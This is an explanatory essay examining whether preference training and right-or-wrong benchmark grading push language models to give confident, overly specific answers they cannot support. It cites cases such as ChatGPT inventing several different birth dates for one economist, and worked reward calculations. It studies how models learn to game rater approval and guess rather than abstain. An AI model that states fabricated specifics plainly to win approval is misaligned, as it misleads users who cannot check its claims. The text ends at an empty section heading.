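# Does preference training reward confident detail that the evidence does not support?

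## Background: preference training, specific answers and calibration

Preference training, or preference optimization, tunes a language model towards answers that people judge better. A language model writes text by assigning probabilities to the next word or piece of a word, and its first training teaches it to imitate written text in general. Preference training then helps turn it into an assistant. Human raters compare pairs of answers to the same question, and developers adjust the model to produce more answers like the ones the raters chose. In many datasets, another language model does the rating instead.

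Preference training depends on what raters notice, and raters often have no quick way to check an exact date, a name or a percentage. An exact answer may look more helpful to them than a vaguer one that is true. If raters favour the exact answers, training could teach models to supply details they cannot reliably get right.

### One question, four answers

In December 2023, Yona, Aharoni and Geva asked ChatGPT "When was Mark Bils born?" several times (*Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, 2024). The replies included 22 March 1958, 19 May 1958 and 15 August 1958. Bils was born on 1 December 1958. The replies agree only on the year, which suggests that the model had learned it and was guessing the day and month.

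A person in the same position could honestly give only the year. Yona and colleagues observe that people do this all the time: a parent gives a child's full date of birth, while someone who half remembers a celebrity's gives a year or a decade. A hedged date, such as "probably 22 March 1958", is also honest, but it doesn't show which part is in doubt. Ellinger and Groh (2026) make this point in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* with the answer "probably March 10, 1879" about Einstein, where the doubt could concern the day, the month or the year. Answering "I don't know" asserts nothing false but leaves out the year. The fourth possible reply, "22 March 1958" without a hedge, looks the most complete but is wrong.

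Allowing a model to abstain does not always stop it from guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to give the day and month only if known. Three attempts produced three different dates, none in the right season.

The Bils case is not isolated. Ellinger and Groh asked Ministral 3 3B, a small open model, for the birth and death dates of prominent people, and 38.36% of its answers were correct. When they reduced every more specific answer to just the year, 74.53% were correct. Some gain is automatic, since a year is easier to get right than an exact day. But for roughly a third of the questions, the model had given the correct year with a wrong month or day.

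### How preference training works

The wrong dates originate in pretraining, before any rater is involved. This first and largest stage fits the model to a very large body of text by next-word prediction. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, showed why pretrained models are prone to getting birthdays wrong even if that text contains no errors. Models can learn spelling from its patterns and the capitals of countries from repetition, but a birthday can't be inferred from anything else about a person and may occur only once. In a simplified setting, they proved that a pretrained model's error rate on such facts should be at least about the share of them that occur exactly once in the training text. If that share is 20%, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Preference training may then remove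 these errors, leave them unchanged or add to them.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the stages that usually follow. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on good examples of the task, such as helpful dialogue. The fine-tuned model then writes pairs of answers to many prompts, and raters mark the better one in each pair.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developers next train a reward model, a second network that reads a question *x* and an answer and returns a single score *r*. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives the probability that a rater prefers answer *A* to answer *B*:

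$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}}$$

The predicted chance that a rater prefers one answer to the other depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance, and a gap of 0.4 gives the higher-scoring answer about 60%. Training chooses the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable, so if raters preferred the exact date to the bare year in six out of ten comparisons, the fitted gap would be about 0.4. The formula has no term for raters' reasons, so the gap would be the same whether they valued accuracy or the appearance of thoroughness.

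The last stage tunes the language model, written π, to score well without moving too far from the starting model, π<sub>ref</sub>, which is normally the fine-tuned model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's answers *y*. The second is a penalty for shifting the model's answer probabilities. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far they have shifted, and β sets how strong the penalty is. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards odd answers on which the reward model is unreliable, or produce only a few high-scoring answers.

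This objective has an exact solution, which shows how a mild preference among raters can lead a model to give one kind of answer almost every time. The optimal model multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e<sup>r/β</sup> and rescales, so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the starting model gives a full date half the time and the bare year half the time, and every full date scores 0.4 higher than the year. With β at 1, full dates rise to 60% of answers, the same rate at which raters prefer them. With β at 0.1, the odds become e<sup>4</sup>, or about 55 to 1, and the model gives a full date 98% of the time. A real training run may not reach this optimum, but the objective pushes in this direction. The relative odds of 22 March, 19 May and 15 August do not change, because all three earn the same score, so the model names a day far more often without having learned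 anything about Bils's birthday.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, rearranges the same solution to express the reward in terms of the tuned and starting models' probabilities. Developers can then train the language model directly on the comparisons, towards the same objective, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

### Specificity, confidence and calibration

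Specificity, or granularity, is how narrow a claim is. For example, "14 March 1879" is more specific than "1879", and "San Diego" is more specific than "California". Specificity is unsupported when a claim is more specific than the model's knowledge or the available evidence justifies, even if the claim is true. If one of ChatGPT's guesses had been 1 December, the day would have been correct but still unsupported.

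Researchers can't measure a model's knowledge directly, so they estimate it, often from repeated answers to the same question. Ellinger and Groh draw twenty answers to a question and take the most specific value that at least sixteen of them share. They acknowledge a known weakness of this method, which is that a model can give the same false answer all twenty times.

Confidence is a separate property. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes the probability a model assigns to its own words (usually called token probability), the confidence it states ("I am 80% sure"), and behaviour such as hedging or refusing to answer. Token probabilities exist for every answer, but a user normally sees only the text. These forms of confidence can disagree, as when a model assigns a low probability to "22 March" but prints it without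 a qualifier.

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that claims it is 70% confident in are right 70% of the time. A calibrated model can still give mostly false answers. Suppose a model assigns 2% probability to each of fifty possible birth dates, and each date is right in 2% of such cases. Its token probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but if it answers by sampling one date, the answer is false 98% of the time. Calibrated probabilities protect the reader only if the answer reflects them, by hedging, making a less specific claim or abstaining.

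The common summary measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) defines by sorting predictions into equal-width bins by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\left|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\right|$$

Here *B<sub>m</sub>* is the set of predictions in bin *m* and *N* is the total number of predictions. Suppose a model answers 100 birth-date questions, and the answers are split into two bins, with confidence below and above 50%. It gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 42 (70%) right, a gap of 0.20. It gives the other 40 at 40% confidence and gets 14 (35%) right, a gap of 0.05. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14.

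A model can have a low ECE even when its stated confidence is useless for telling good answers from bad. The same model got 56 of the 100 answers right, so if it had attached "56% sure" to every one, its ECE would have been zero. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also warn that ECE depends on how the analyst draws the bins. Birth dates raise another problem because confidence applies to a particular claim. The evidence might justify 95% confidence in "1958" but only 3% in "22 March 1958", and a single number for the whole answer cannot express both.

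### Length, agreement and strong wording

Length is a poor measure of how specific an answer is. In *Granuscore*, Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues (2026) tested whether word count could sort correct answers to the same question from coarse to fine. It ordered 51.54% of pairs correctly, which is close to chance. A paragraph on Bils's generation of Americans may be no more precise than "the middle of the twentieth century", while "22 March 1958" is falsely exact in three words. Ellinger and colleagues also distinguish granularity from the amount of description in a sentence. "The skateboarder won the competition and set a new record" conveys more than "The skateboarder won the competition", but it doesn't refer to the skateboarder or the competition any more narrowly.

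Length is sometimes more informative. When Ellinger and Groh had people compare the granularity of whole answers, word count agreed modestly with their judgements. It did better than Granuscore, a measure built for the purpose, but a combination of the two did best. An experiment on specificity therefore has to control for length and cannot use it as a measure of specificity.

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, is another known side effect of RLHF. It can also produce wrong answers with exact details. For example, a user who asks "He was born in May, wasn't he?" may get "Yes, on 19 May". Yona and colleagues' question contained no date to agree with, so sycophancy cannot explain the answers about Bils.

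Strong wording is the hardest to separate from detail because the two so often occur together. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) sort phrases that express certainty or uncertainty into strengtheners, such as "I'm 100% certain", and weakeners, more commonly called hedges, such as "I'm not sure, maybe". Either kind can accompany any level of detail. For example, "I am certain he was born in 1958" is strongly worded but gives only the year, while "possibly 22 March 1958" gives an exact date with a hedge.

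Readers treat an answer with neither kind of phrase as if it were confident. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people hard questions about capital cities, each with the opening words of an AI agent's reply, and asked whether they would rely on the reply or look the answer up. Participants relied on the reply nearly 90% of the time, both when the opening was strengthened and when it was plain, such as "The answer is". After a hedge, about 90% chose to look the answer up. Readers are therefore likely to trust an exact date stated plainly as much as one stated with a confident phrase. However, participants never saw the answers, so the experiment measures only the effect of wording, not the effect of detail.

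### The hypothesis as a chain

The suspicion that preference training rewards unsupported detail combines several claims, and each of them could fail separately:

1. Raters prefer the more specific or more confident of two answers, even when it is no more accurate.
2. Reward models trained on their choices give such answers higher scores.
3. Optimization makes the tuned model produce them more often than the starting model did.
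4. The added detail or confidence exceeds what the model knows, so that more of its exact claims are false or its confidence runs further ahead of its accuracy.

Each link in the chain needs separate tests for detail and confidence. A finding that raters dislike "I think" does not show that they would choose "22 March 1958" over "1958". DPO has no separate reward model, so for models trained with it the chain runs directly from the raters' choices to the tuned model. The last link also matters, because added detail improves an answer when the model has the facts. Why raters might favor detail they cannot check depends largely on how often they catch the errors.

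Preference training may not make a habit more common even when raters and reward models favour it. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) studied a quite different habit, the phrase "rather than", which recent commercial models use heavily. In two datasets with human raters, the odds that a response was chosen were 37% and 24% higher when it contained the phrase, with length held constant. Four open reward models also scored sentences higher with a "rather than" clause than with another clause of the same length. But in Tülu 3 8B, an open model whose developers published a version after each training stage, the phrase was no more common after preference training than before. That comparison is small, and the language models that rated responses for Tülu's own data favoured the phrase only slightly.

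Unsupported dates have other possible causes. Yona and colleagues conjecture that models reproduce formats common in their training text, where birth dates are often given in full. Kalai and colleagues put much of the blame on benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know", because developers use benchmark scores to select models. Either cause could produce "22 March 1958" even if no rater had preferred it. An exact wrong date from a finished chatbot is therefore weak evidence about preference training. Asking the same model the same questions immediately before and after that stage gives stronger evidence.

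## Why an unsupported detail can earn more reward

A rater who could check every date would favour a model that gives only the year when that is all it knows. But raters often can't check, and a short calculation with illustrative numbers shows how much that matters.

### A worked example

For example, a model might be asked for someone's date of birth. The year it gives is right with probability 0.95, and its best guess at the exact day is right with probability 0.30. A rater gives 1 point for a year they accept, 1.5 points for a full date they accept, and −1 for any answer in which they notice an error. If the rater misses an error, the answer earns the same points as a correct one.

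Let *d* be the detection rate, the probability that the rater notices an error. The year is wrong 5% of the time, and being caught turns 1 point into −1, a loss of 2. The date is wrong 70% of the time, and being caught costs 2.5 points. The average payoffs are therefore:

$$\text{year: } 1 - 0.05 \times 2d = 1 - 0.1d \qquad\qquad \text{date: } 1.5 - 0.70 \times 2.5d = 1.5 - 1.75d$$

The date earns more than the year when *d* is below about 0.30. RLHF's penalized objective multiplies the odds of giving the date instead of the year by e raised to the payoff gap divided by β. The last column of the table shows this effect with β at 0.1.

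| Detection rate | Year earns | Date earns | Odds of giving the date multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 148 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 1.33 | 28 |
| 0.2 | 0.98 | 1.15 | 5.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.90 | −0.25 | 0.00001 |

At a detection rate of 0.2, a full date earns 1.15 and the year alone earns 0.98. If those payoffs were reward-model scores, the gap of 0.17 would mean that raters chose the full date in only 54% of comparisons. Yet training would raise the share of answers in which a model gives the full date from 50% to 85%, or from 10% to 38%.

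At that detection rate, even a date that is certain to be wrong gets past the rater 80% of the time and earns 1.0 on average, which is more than the year earns. Picking a day at random earns less than giving the year only when raters catch more than about 21% of errors. If they caught every error, the date would need at least a 76% chance of being right to be the better choice.

### What the result depends on

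Including the date earns more reward here because raters score detailed answers higher, miss most errors, and deduct only a little for the ones they catch. A large enough change to any of these reverses the result, and researchers could test each one.

Without the bonus for detail, the date would earn 1 − 1.4*d* and could never earn more than the year. To measure the bonus, researchers could show raters pairs of true answers, such as "1958" and "1 December 1958". A bonus of 0.5 implies that raters would choose the date in 62% of these pairs. If they chose it in less than about 57%, the bonus would be too small for the date to earn more than the year at a detection rate of 0.2.

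Researchers could measure the detection rate by planting wrong dates among the answers and counting how many the raters catch. A rate above 30% would refute the example as it stands. The rate probably varies with the kind of fact. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that RLHF and DPO reduce some falsehoods, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. That would fit the calculation if raters recognise a familiar myth more easily than a wrong birthday.

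The penalty applies only when raters notice the error. At a detection rate of 0.2, the year earns more reward than the date only if the penalty for a caught error exceeds about 2.3 points. At 0.05, the penalty would have to be nearly 14 points. A test could ask raters to choose between a true year and a date they have already recognised as wrong. The assumed penalty of 1 point implies that they would choose the year 88% of the time. For the year to earn more reward at a detection rate of 0.2, they would have to choose it more than about 96% of the time.

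The calculation also assumes that the reward model scores all full dates alike. If it instead scored the true date at 1.5 and false dates at 1.0, training would strongly favour the true date over the false ones, provided that the language model gave it some probability to begin with.

A hedge doesn't change how often the date is right, so its effect on reward needs a separate calculation. Suppose "probably 22 March 1958" earns 1.2 points when accepted and loses half a point when caught, since the model admitted some doubt. It then averages 1.2 − 1.19*d*, where *d* is the share of errors that raters catch. The same date without the hedge earns more whenever raters catch fewer than about 54% of errors. Below that rate, training on these rewards would remove the hedge, and the model would give no more false dates than before but sound surer of them.

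### Right-or-wrong grading also rewards guessing

Grading can reward guessing even when the grader has every correct answer and does not favor detail. In a 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues argued this about benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday then earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, some guess has a higher expected score than abstaining. Web search helps a model find answers, but the incentive to guess remains when the search fails.

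Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks featured on influential leaderboards, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to an unhelpful reply and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations, so a made-up answer could still outscore an admission of ignorance.

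Two OpenAI models show the effect on a ranking. Kalai and colleagues ran both on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, for the version of the paper that appeared in *Nature* in 2026:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

o4-mini scores higher on accuracy alone, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. Subtracting even a tenth of a point for each error would reverse the order. The researchers then told both models that only correct answers would receive credit and that they should guess if unsure. GPT-5-mini's correct answers rose to 21.8%, slightly ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%, and its wrong answers rose to 76.7%. GPT-5-mini therefore had lower accuracy in the first test because it declined to guess.

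This incentive can exist without biased raters, even when the grader catches every error and gives no extra credit for detail, if a wrong answer scores no lower than no answer. Better fact-checking by raters would weaken the incentive in the birthday example, but not on a benchmark that already marks every wrong answer as wrong. Penalizing errors would fix the benchmark but would have little effect where raters rarely notice them.

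Right-or-wrong grading does not always favour detail either. If the grader accepts "1958" as correct, the year earns 0.95 points on average and the full date only 0.30, so the model should give the year. Ellinger and Groh warn that accuracy alone can favour coarse answers and ignore the information they leave out. Right-or-wrong grading pushes a model towards an unsupported day only if the question demands a day or the grader rejects anything less exact. Many benchmarks work this way. Kalai and colleagues observe that right-or-wrong grading typically gives no credit to an answer that omits doubtful details, and that bluffs are often specific, such as "September 30" where "Sometime in autumn" would be honest.

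### Scoring with a confidence threshold

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model in the question how sure it should be before answering, and setting a penalty to match. If the threshold is *t*, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model that is right with probability *p* can expect

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

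points from answering, which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*.

With a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, but the formula gives 3, as does the *Nature* version.) A model that is 30% sure of the exact day can expect 0.30 − 0.70 × 3 = −1.8 points from giving it, so it should say "I don't know". If the question asks only for the year and the model is 95% sure, it can expect 0.95 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.8 points, so it should answer. With a threshold of 0.25, the penalty falls to a third of a point, and the model can expect about 0.07 points from guessing the day, so it should guess.

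Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and several human exams use them. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty and that established benchmarks should adopt this practice. If the penalty is hidden, a model that answers less often does best under some penalties, while one that answers more often does best under others. Stating the penalty lets a single model do best under all of them by adjusting how often it answers. Kalai and colleagues doubt that separate hallucination tests would be enough, because developers would still choose models by their accuracy on the main benchmarks.

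The *Nature* paper tested whether the new scoring would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each answered the SimpleQA questions twice and abstained when their two answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered every model's accuracy, GPT-5's from 49% to 42%. When the question stated a penalty equivalent to losing 1 point per error, the safeguard raised every model's score, GPT-5's from 0.18 to 0.30. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so abstaining on every question would have scored higher. They abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. The results show that accuracy scores discourage a useful safeguard. But the experiment changed the prompts and the scoring, not the training, so it doesn't show how much of the guessing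 in finished models comes from developers chasing those scores.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a threshold, so a model could do well on a test that states one and still be too cautious or not cautious enough in an ordinary conversation. They also call the division of answers into correct, wrong and "I don't know" incomplete, since it doesn't distinguish small errors from large ones or account for hedges and omitted details.

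Ellinger and Groh's scoring does give credit to an answer that omits doubtful details. A correct answer earns more the further it narrows the possibilities from a span of a thousand years. A correct day earns 1 point and a correct year about 0.54, while an answer with any error loses 1 point and giving no answer earns 0. With the probabilities from the birthday example, the year averages 0.46 points and the date −0.40. Relative to the reward for a year, the bonus for detail is larger than the one that made the date score higher with human raters. The date still scores lower here because the grader checks every answer against a reference.

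Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense propose keeping the benchmarks' scoring and reporting a calibration score beside it. They consider this compatible with changing the scoring. But Kalai and colleagues caution that calibration error doesn't measure hallucination, since a calibrated model can still give mostly false answers.

### People accept some error for a narrower answer

People can prefer a narrow estimate that is wrong to a wide one that is right. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995), Yaniv and Foster had participants rank estimates of uncertain quantities by preference. One quantity was the number of United Nations member countries in 1987. Participants saw two estimates, "140–150" and "50–300", and learned that the correct number was 159. About 90% preferred "140–150", although only the wider range contained the right answer.

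These participants knew that the narrow estimate was wrong, so undetected errors cannot explain their choice. Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, explain it as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. They measure error as an estimate's distance from the truth divided by the width of its range. On this measure, "140–150" misses by 1.4 times its width, and "130–132" would miss by 14 times. They suggest that people might dislike "130–132" more because it claims so much precision.

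By the same measure, ChatGPT's "22 March 1958" for Mark Bils, who was born on 1 December, does very badly. It is precise to the day but off by 254 days, while the answer "1958" contains the true date. The experiment therefore supports the idea that people prefer narrow answers that are nearly right, but it gives little reason to think they would choose a wildly wrong exact date if they knew it was wrong.

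People also give narrower answers than they can support. In one of the 1997 studies, 43 people were asked for ranges they were 95% sure contained the right answer, but only 43% of the ranges did. The typical participant would have needed ranges 17 times wider to reach 95%, and students in class demonstrations often called ranges like that worthless. Yaniv and Foster also describe a 1993 experiment by Bar-Hillel and Neter in which people guessed a person's field from a description. They often chose a narrow category, such as physics, over a broader one that included it, such as natural sciences. In one version, they did so even though the broader answer had a higher expected payoff.

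Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that people who know little are the most likely to give a more precise answer than their confidence justifies. People who know a fair amount can usually find an answer that is both informative enough to give and broad enough to be confident in, but people who know less may not. Participants who had no such answer often chose precision over confidence, even though they were free to be vaguer. When "don't know" was available, they could give that answer instead.

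Yaniv and Foster suggest that the timing of rewards adds to the pressure to be informative. A listener can tell at once whether a forecast is informative but learns only later whether it was accurate. Preference training can make this imbalance worse. If a rater chooses an answer without checking it, and nobody revises the choice later, the model is rewarded for being informative and never penalized for being wrong.

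### When the preference is reasonable

A preference for detail is sometimes reasonable. A forecast that inflation will be between 2% and 20% is likely to be right but almost useless, while a forecast of 5% can help with a decision even if the true figure is 5.6%. The philosophers Kevin Dorst and Matthew Mandelkern defend such guesses against the charge of overconfidence. Someone asked who will win a nomination may name one candidate because that is more informative than naming two, even though they know that an answer naming two is more likely to be right.

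This defence works best when the listener knows the answer is a guess and when a near miss is still useful, which it isn't for a birth date on an official form. The harm a wrong answer could do also matters. Kalai and colleagues contrast an invented expansion of an acronym, which may do little damage, with an invented capacity limit for an elevator. A rater who rewards detail equally in both cases ignores a difference that would matter to the user.

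Between people, precision is also a useful signal. In Yaniv and Foster's 1997 studies, people who gave narrower ranges tended to make smaller errors, with average correlations between range width and error of 0.71 to 0.82. A listener who prefers narrow estimates therefore often chooses the better-informed speaker. But ChatGPT's three dates for Bils were all exact to the day. A reader who judged them like a person's estimates would expect errors of about a day, and they were wrong by 108, 196 and 254 days.

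## What human raters do with hedged and assertive answers

The birthday calculation used two assumptions about hedges: that raters give "probably 22 March 1958" slightly less credit than the same date without "probably", and that they catch errors equally often in both. Experiments on tone can test each assumption if the answers differ only in tone. That is hard to arrange because a model told to sound unsure tends to write a shorter answer with less information.

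### Assertive answers and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, varied tone by giving language models instructions that the raters never saw. They told the models to answer either "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", as if they didn't know the topic, or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". They used a second pair of instructions to request simple or complex language. Five models summarized news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions, producing 1,500 answers in all.

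One group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of the answers from 1 to 5, a second group marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex each answer was. An instruction about tone could change both how many errors an answer contains and how many of them the crowdworkers notice. The researchers therefore labelled 300 examples for each type of error themselves and treated these labels as an estimate of the truth.

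The crowdworkers marked fewer factual errors than the researchers did. The gap grew when the answers were assertive and shrank when they were cautious. The crowdworkers marked about as many factual errors in answers written in complex language as in simpler ones.

By the researchers' labels, the cautious answers contained fewer factual errors than answers written without any tone instruction, probably because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The crowdworkers still marked more errors in the cautious answers, because the caution made them look less accurate.

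This matters for the birthday calculation. If raters catch 50% of errors in both wordings, the flat date scores about 0.63 points and the hedged date about 0.61. With β at 0.1, that gap multiplies the odds of dropping the hedge by only 1.2. If raters instead catch 40% of the errors in flat dates and 60% of those in hedged ones, the scores become 0.80 and 0.49, and the odds of dropping the hedge rise 23-fold. These rates are invented, and Hosking and colleagues did not test birthdays, but they did find a difference in this direction.

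This evidence has two weaknesses. The researchers who designed the experiment also supplied the reference labels, which they acknowledge are not strictly unbiased. The instructions to the model also changed more than its tone. When asked how to make sloe gin, the model Command 52B gave a recipe with a litre of gin, 500 grams of sloes and 250 grams of sugar. When told to be assertive, it gave a different recipe, also with quantities. When told to be unsure, it replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin, outlined how to make ordinary gin and suggested a recipe website. A rater may have disliked that last reply mainly because it lacked the recipe, rather than because of its tone.

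The cautious instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of their main results, but including them did not change the conclusions much. The remaining cautious answers were still shorter, so the experiment cannot fully separate raters' dislike of doubt from their dislike of short answers.

### Assertiveness and overall quality

Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, and the cautious answers had the lowest quality ratings. Hosking and colleagues could not determine which caused which. Raters may reward an assertive tone, or they may perceive good answers as more assertive. Completeness could also raise both ratings, as the sloe gin replies suggest.

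Another of their experiments suggests that a general impression of quality could be the cause. Crowdworkers judged 900 answers, and as a check the researchers sometimes showed them an answer that the same model had written to a different request. These answers were irrelevant but no more likely to be false, yet the crowdworkers marked more factual errors in them. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people's first impression of an answer influences their later judgements of specific qualities. If so, an assertive opening could affect the accuracy rating as well as the overall score.

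In the same experiment, refusing a reasonable request lowered an answer's overall score the most. Factual errors and errors in reporting the text the model had been given lowered it much less. Annotators also agreed far more about refusals (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about factual errors (0.64), which are harder to spot.

Hosking and colleagues offer only preliminary evidence that training on such ratings makes models more assertive. At the same rated quality, Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Command 52B. But the two models come from different companies and differ in size, and Cohere had also fine-tuned Command on preference scores, though by a different method. Llama 2's ordinary reply about sloe gin was not obviously bold. It included a warning that making the drink at home might be illegal and advice against trying without proper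 knowledge. The comparison does show that a model can match another's quality ratings while sounding less assertive, as Command did.

### Hedges and strengtheners in preference data

Zhou and colleagues searched four datasets of comparisons that the OpenAssistant project had used to train an open reward model. Two came from OpenAI, one came from Anthropic, and one was synthetic. They compared how often hedges and strengtheners appeared in the chosen and rejected texts.

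| Wording | Share of chosen texts | Share of rejected texts |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 4.47% | 5.02% |
| Strengthener | 2.72% | 2.95% |

Hedges and strengtheners both appeared slightly but significantly more often in rejected texts. Each comparison has one chosen and one rejected text, so these frequencies imply that raters chose about 47% of texts with a hedge and 48% of those with a strengthener, both close to the 50% expected by chance.

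In direct comparisons, raters chose plain text 9% more often than text with a strengthener. They chose hedged text 9% less often than plain text and 8% less often than strengthened text. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against expressed doubt but not in favour of emphatic certainty. In these datasets, "I am certain he was born on 22 March 1958" would have no advantage over the plain date.

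The three figures don't quite fit a single scale. Raters preferred plain text to both hedged text and text with strengtheners by the same margin, so the latter two should be about level, but raters preferred strengtheners to hedges. The texts in each kind of comparison answered different prompts and differed in much besides their markers, which can easily produce gaps of this size.

Accuracy could be one of them. In another part of their work, Zhou and colleagues had nine models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, answer multiple-choice questions under 49 prompts, most of which asked for some expression of certainty. Although the models were overconfident, their answers with a strengthener were right more often (53%) than their answers with a hedge (32%). Random guessing would give 25%.

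Suppose a rater compares a strengthened answer and a hedged one with these accuracy rates. If the rater notices an error in only one, they choose the other, and otherwise they choose at random. The strengthened answer's win rate then exceeds the hedged answer's by 0.21 times the share of errors the rater catches. A rater who catches 20% of errors would choose the strengthened answer about 52% of the time and the hedged one 48%, which is roughly the gap in the preference data. A rater with no feelings about hedges could therefore produce the pattern that Zhou and colleagues found. The accuracy rates in the preference data may be quite different, but unless the texts are matched for accuracy, the bias against hedges remains an interpretation.

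Training could magnify even a bias this small. Suppose raters choose a plain answer over the same answer with a hedge at odds of 1.09 to 1, and a reward model learns exactly that preference. With β at 0.1, a model that started out hedging half its answers would end up hedging about 30% of them.

The actual reward model penalized hedges much more than the raters did. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions such as "What is the capital of X?" with only the opening words of a reply, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, strengtheners 0.82 and hedges −1.86. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between plain openings and hedges would mean that raters choose the plain one more than 99% of the time, far more often than they actually did. The test itself may explain part of this difference, because an opening with no answer after it is very different from the complete texts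 used to train the model. The order of the scores is therefore more reliable than their size. Tests of newer reward models use complete answers.

Zhou and colleagues compared models from different stages of training. In OpenAI's GPT-3 family, the base model and the fine-tuned model used more hedges than strengtheners, while the RLHF model, text-davinci-003, used more strengtheners than hedges. Llama 2's chat models also favoured strengtheners, unlike its base models. However, the chat models had gone through both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, so this comparison cannot separate the effects of the two stages.

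The prompts may explain why RLHF models favour strengtheners when raters do not. The prompts generally asked the models to express a level of certainty, and a model that has to choose between a hedge and a strengthener gets a higher reward for the strengthener, even if the reward model would have scored a plain answer higher still. Without such a request, the models rarely used either kind of marker. In everyday use, this training may therefore produce a plain, unqualified date, which Zhou and colleagues' participants trusted about as much as an emphatic one.

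### Refusals, disclaimers and caution

People may react differently to a hedged answer than to a reply that withholds the answer. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) allows a partial comparison using a much larger set of ratings, the PRISM dataset from late 2023, in which 1,396 people had conversations with 21 language models. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and the person rated every answer from 1 to 100. Chen and colleagues counted features of the 29,347 answers and estimated how each feature related to the rating, comparing answers to the same prompt and adjusting for the other features, the model and the answer's position on the screen.

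Length had the strongest association with an answer's score. Answers one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher. Answers with one standard deviation more refusals and disclaimers, such as statements about being an AI, scored 2.14 points lower. Phrases of caution made almost no difference (0.05 points, with a standard error of 0.16), so even a modest penalty for them is unlikely.

Chen and colleagues chose their caution phrases to match a survey question about safety, so many are probably warnings about harm, which differ from hedges such as "I think" or "probably". Still, the result counts against a general dislike of careful language. It also fits Hosking and colleagues' finding that refusals lower quality scores more than any other error. The penalty for refusals and disclaimers was smaller in conversations about controversial topics, where people may have seen more reason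 for a model to be cautious.

On average, the participants rated the importance of factual and informative answers at 89 out of 100, close behind helpfulness. But they seem to have judged factuality by appearance. They perceived longer answers as more factual and informative. The density of numbers and capitalized words, a crude measure of specific detail, had almost no association with that perception once Chen and colleagues adjusted for length and other features.

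Asking raters for their reasons may not reveal what drives their choices. The reasons PRISM participants gave were closely tied to how well they thought an answer had performed (a standardized association of 0.55), but only weakly tied to measurable features such as length (less than 0.05). A rater who sincerely reports choosing the more factual answer may have chosen the one that looked more factual.

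In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants rated the confidence of genuine answers, hallucinated answers and refusals. They rated definite answers about 46 points more confident than refusals, but genuine answers less than 10 points more confident than hallucinations. Confidence ratings for the hallucinations did not differ reliably between participants who had seen some refusals and those who had seen none, so declining to answer some questions may not make a model's mistakes much more credible.

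### Agreement and a conversational style

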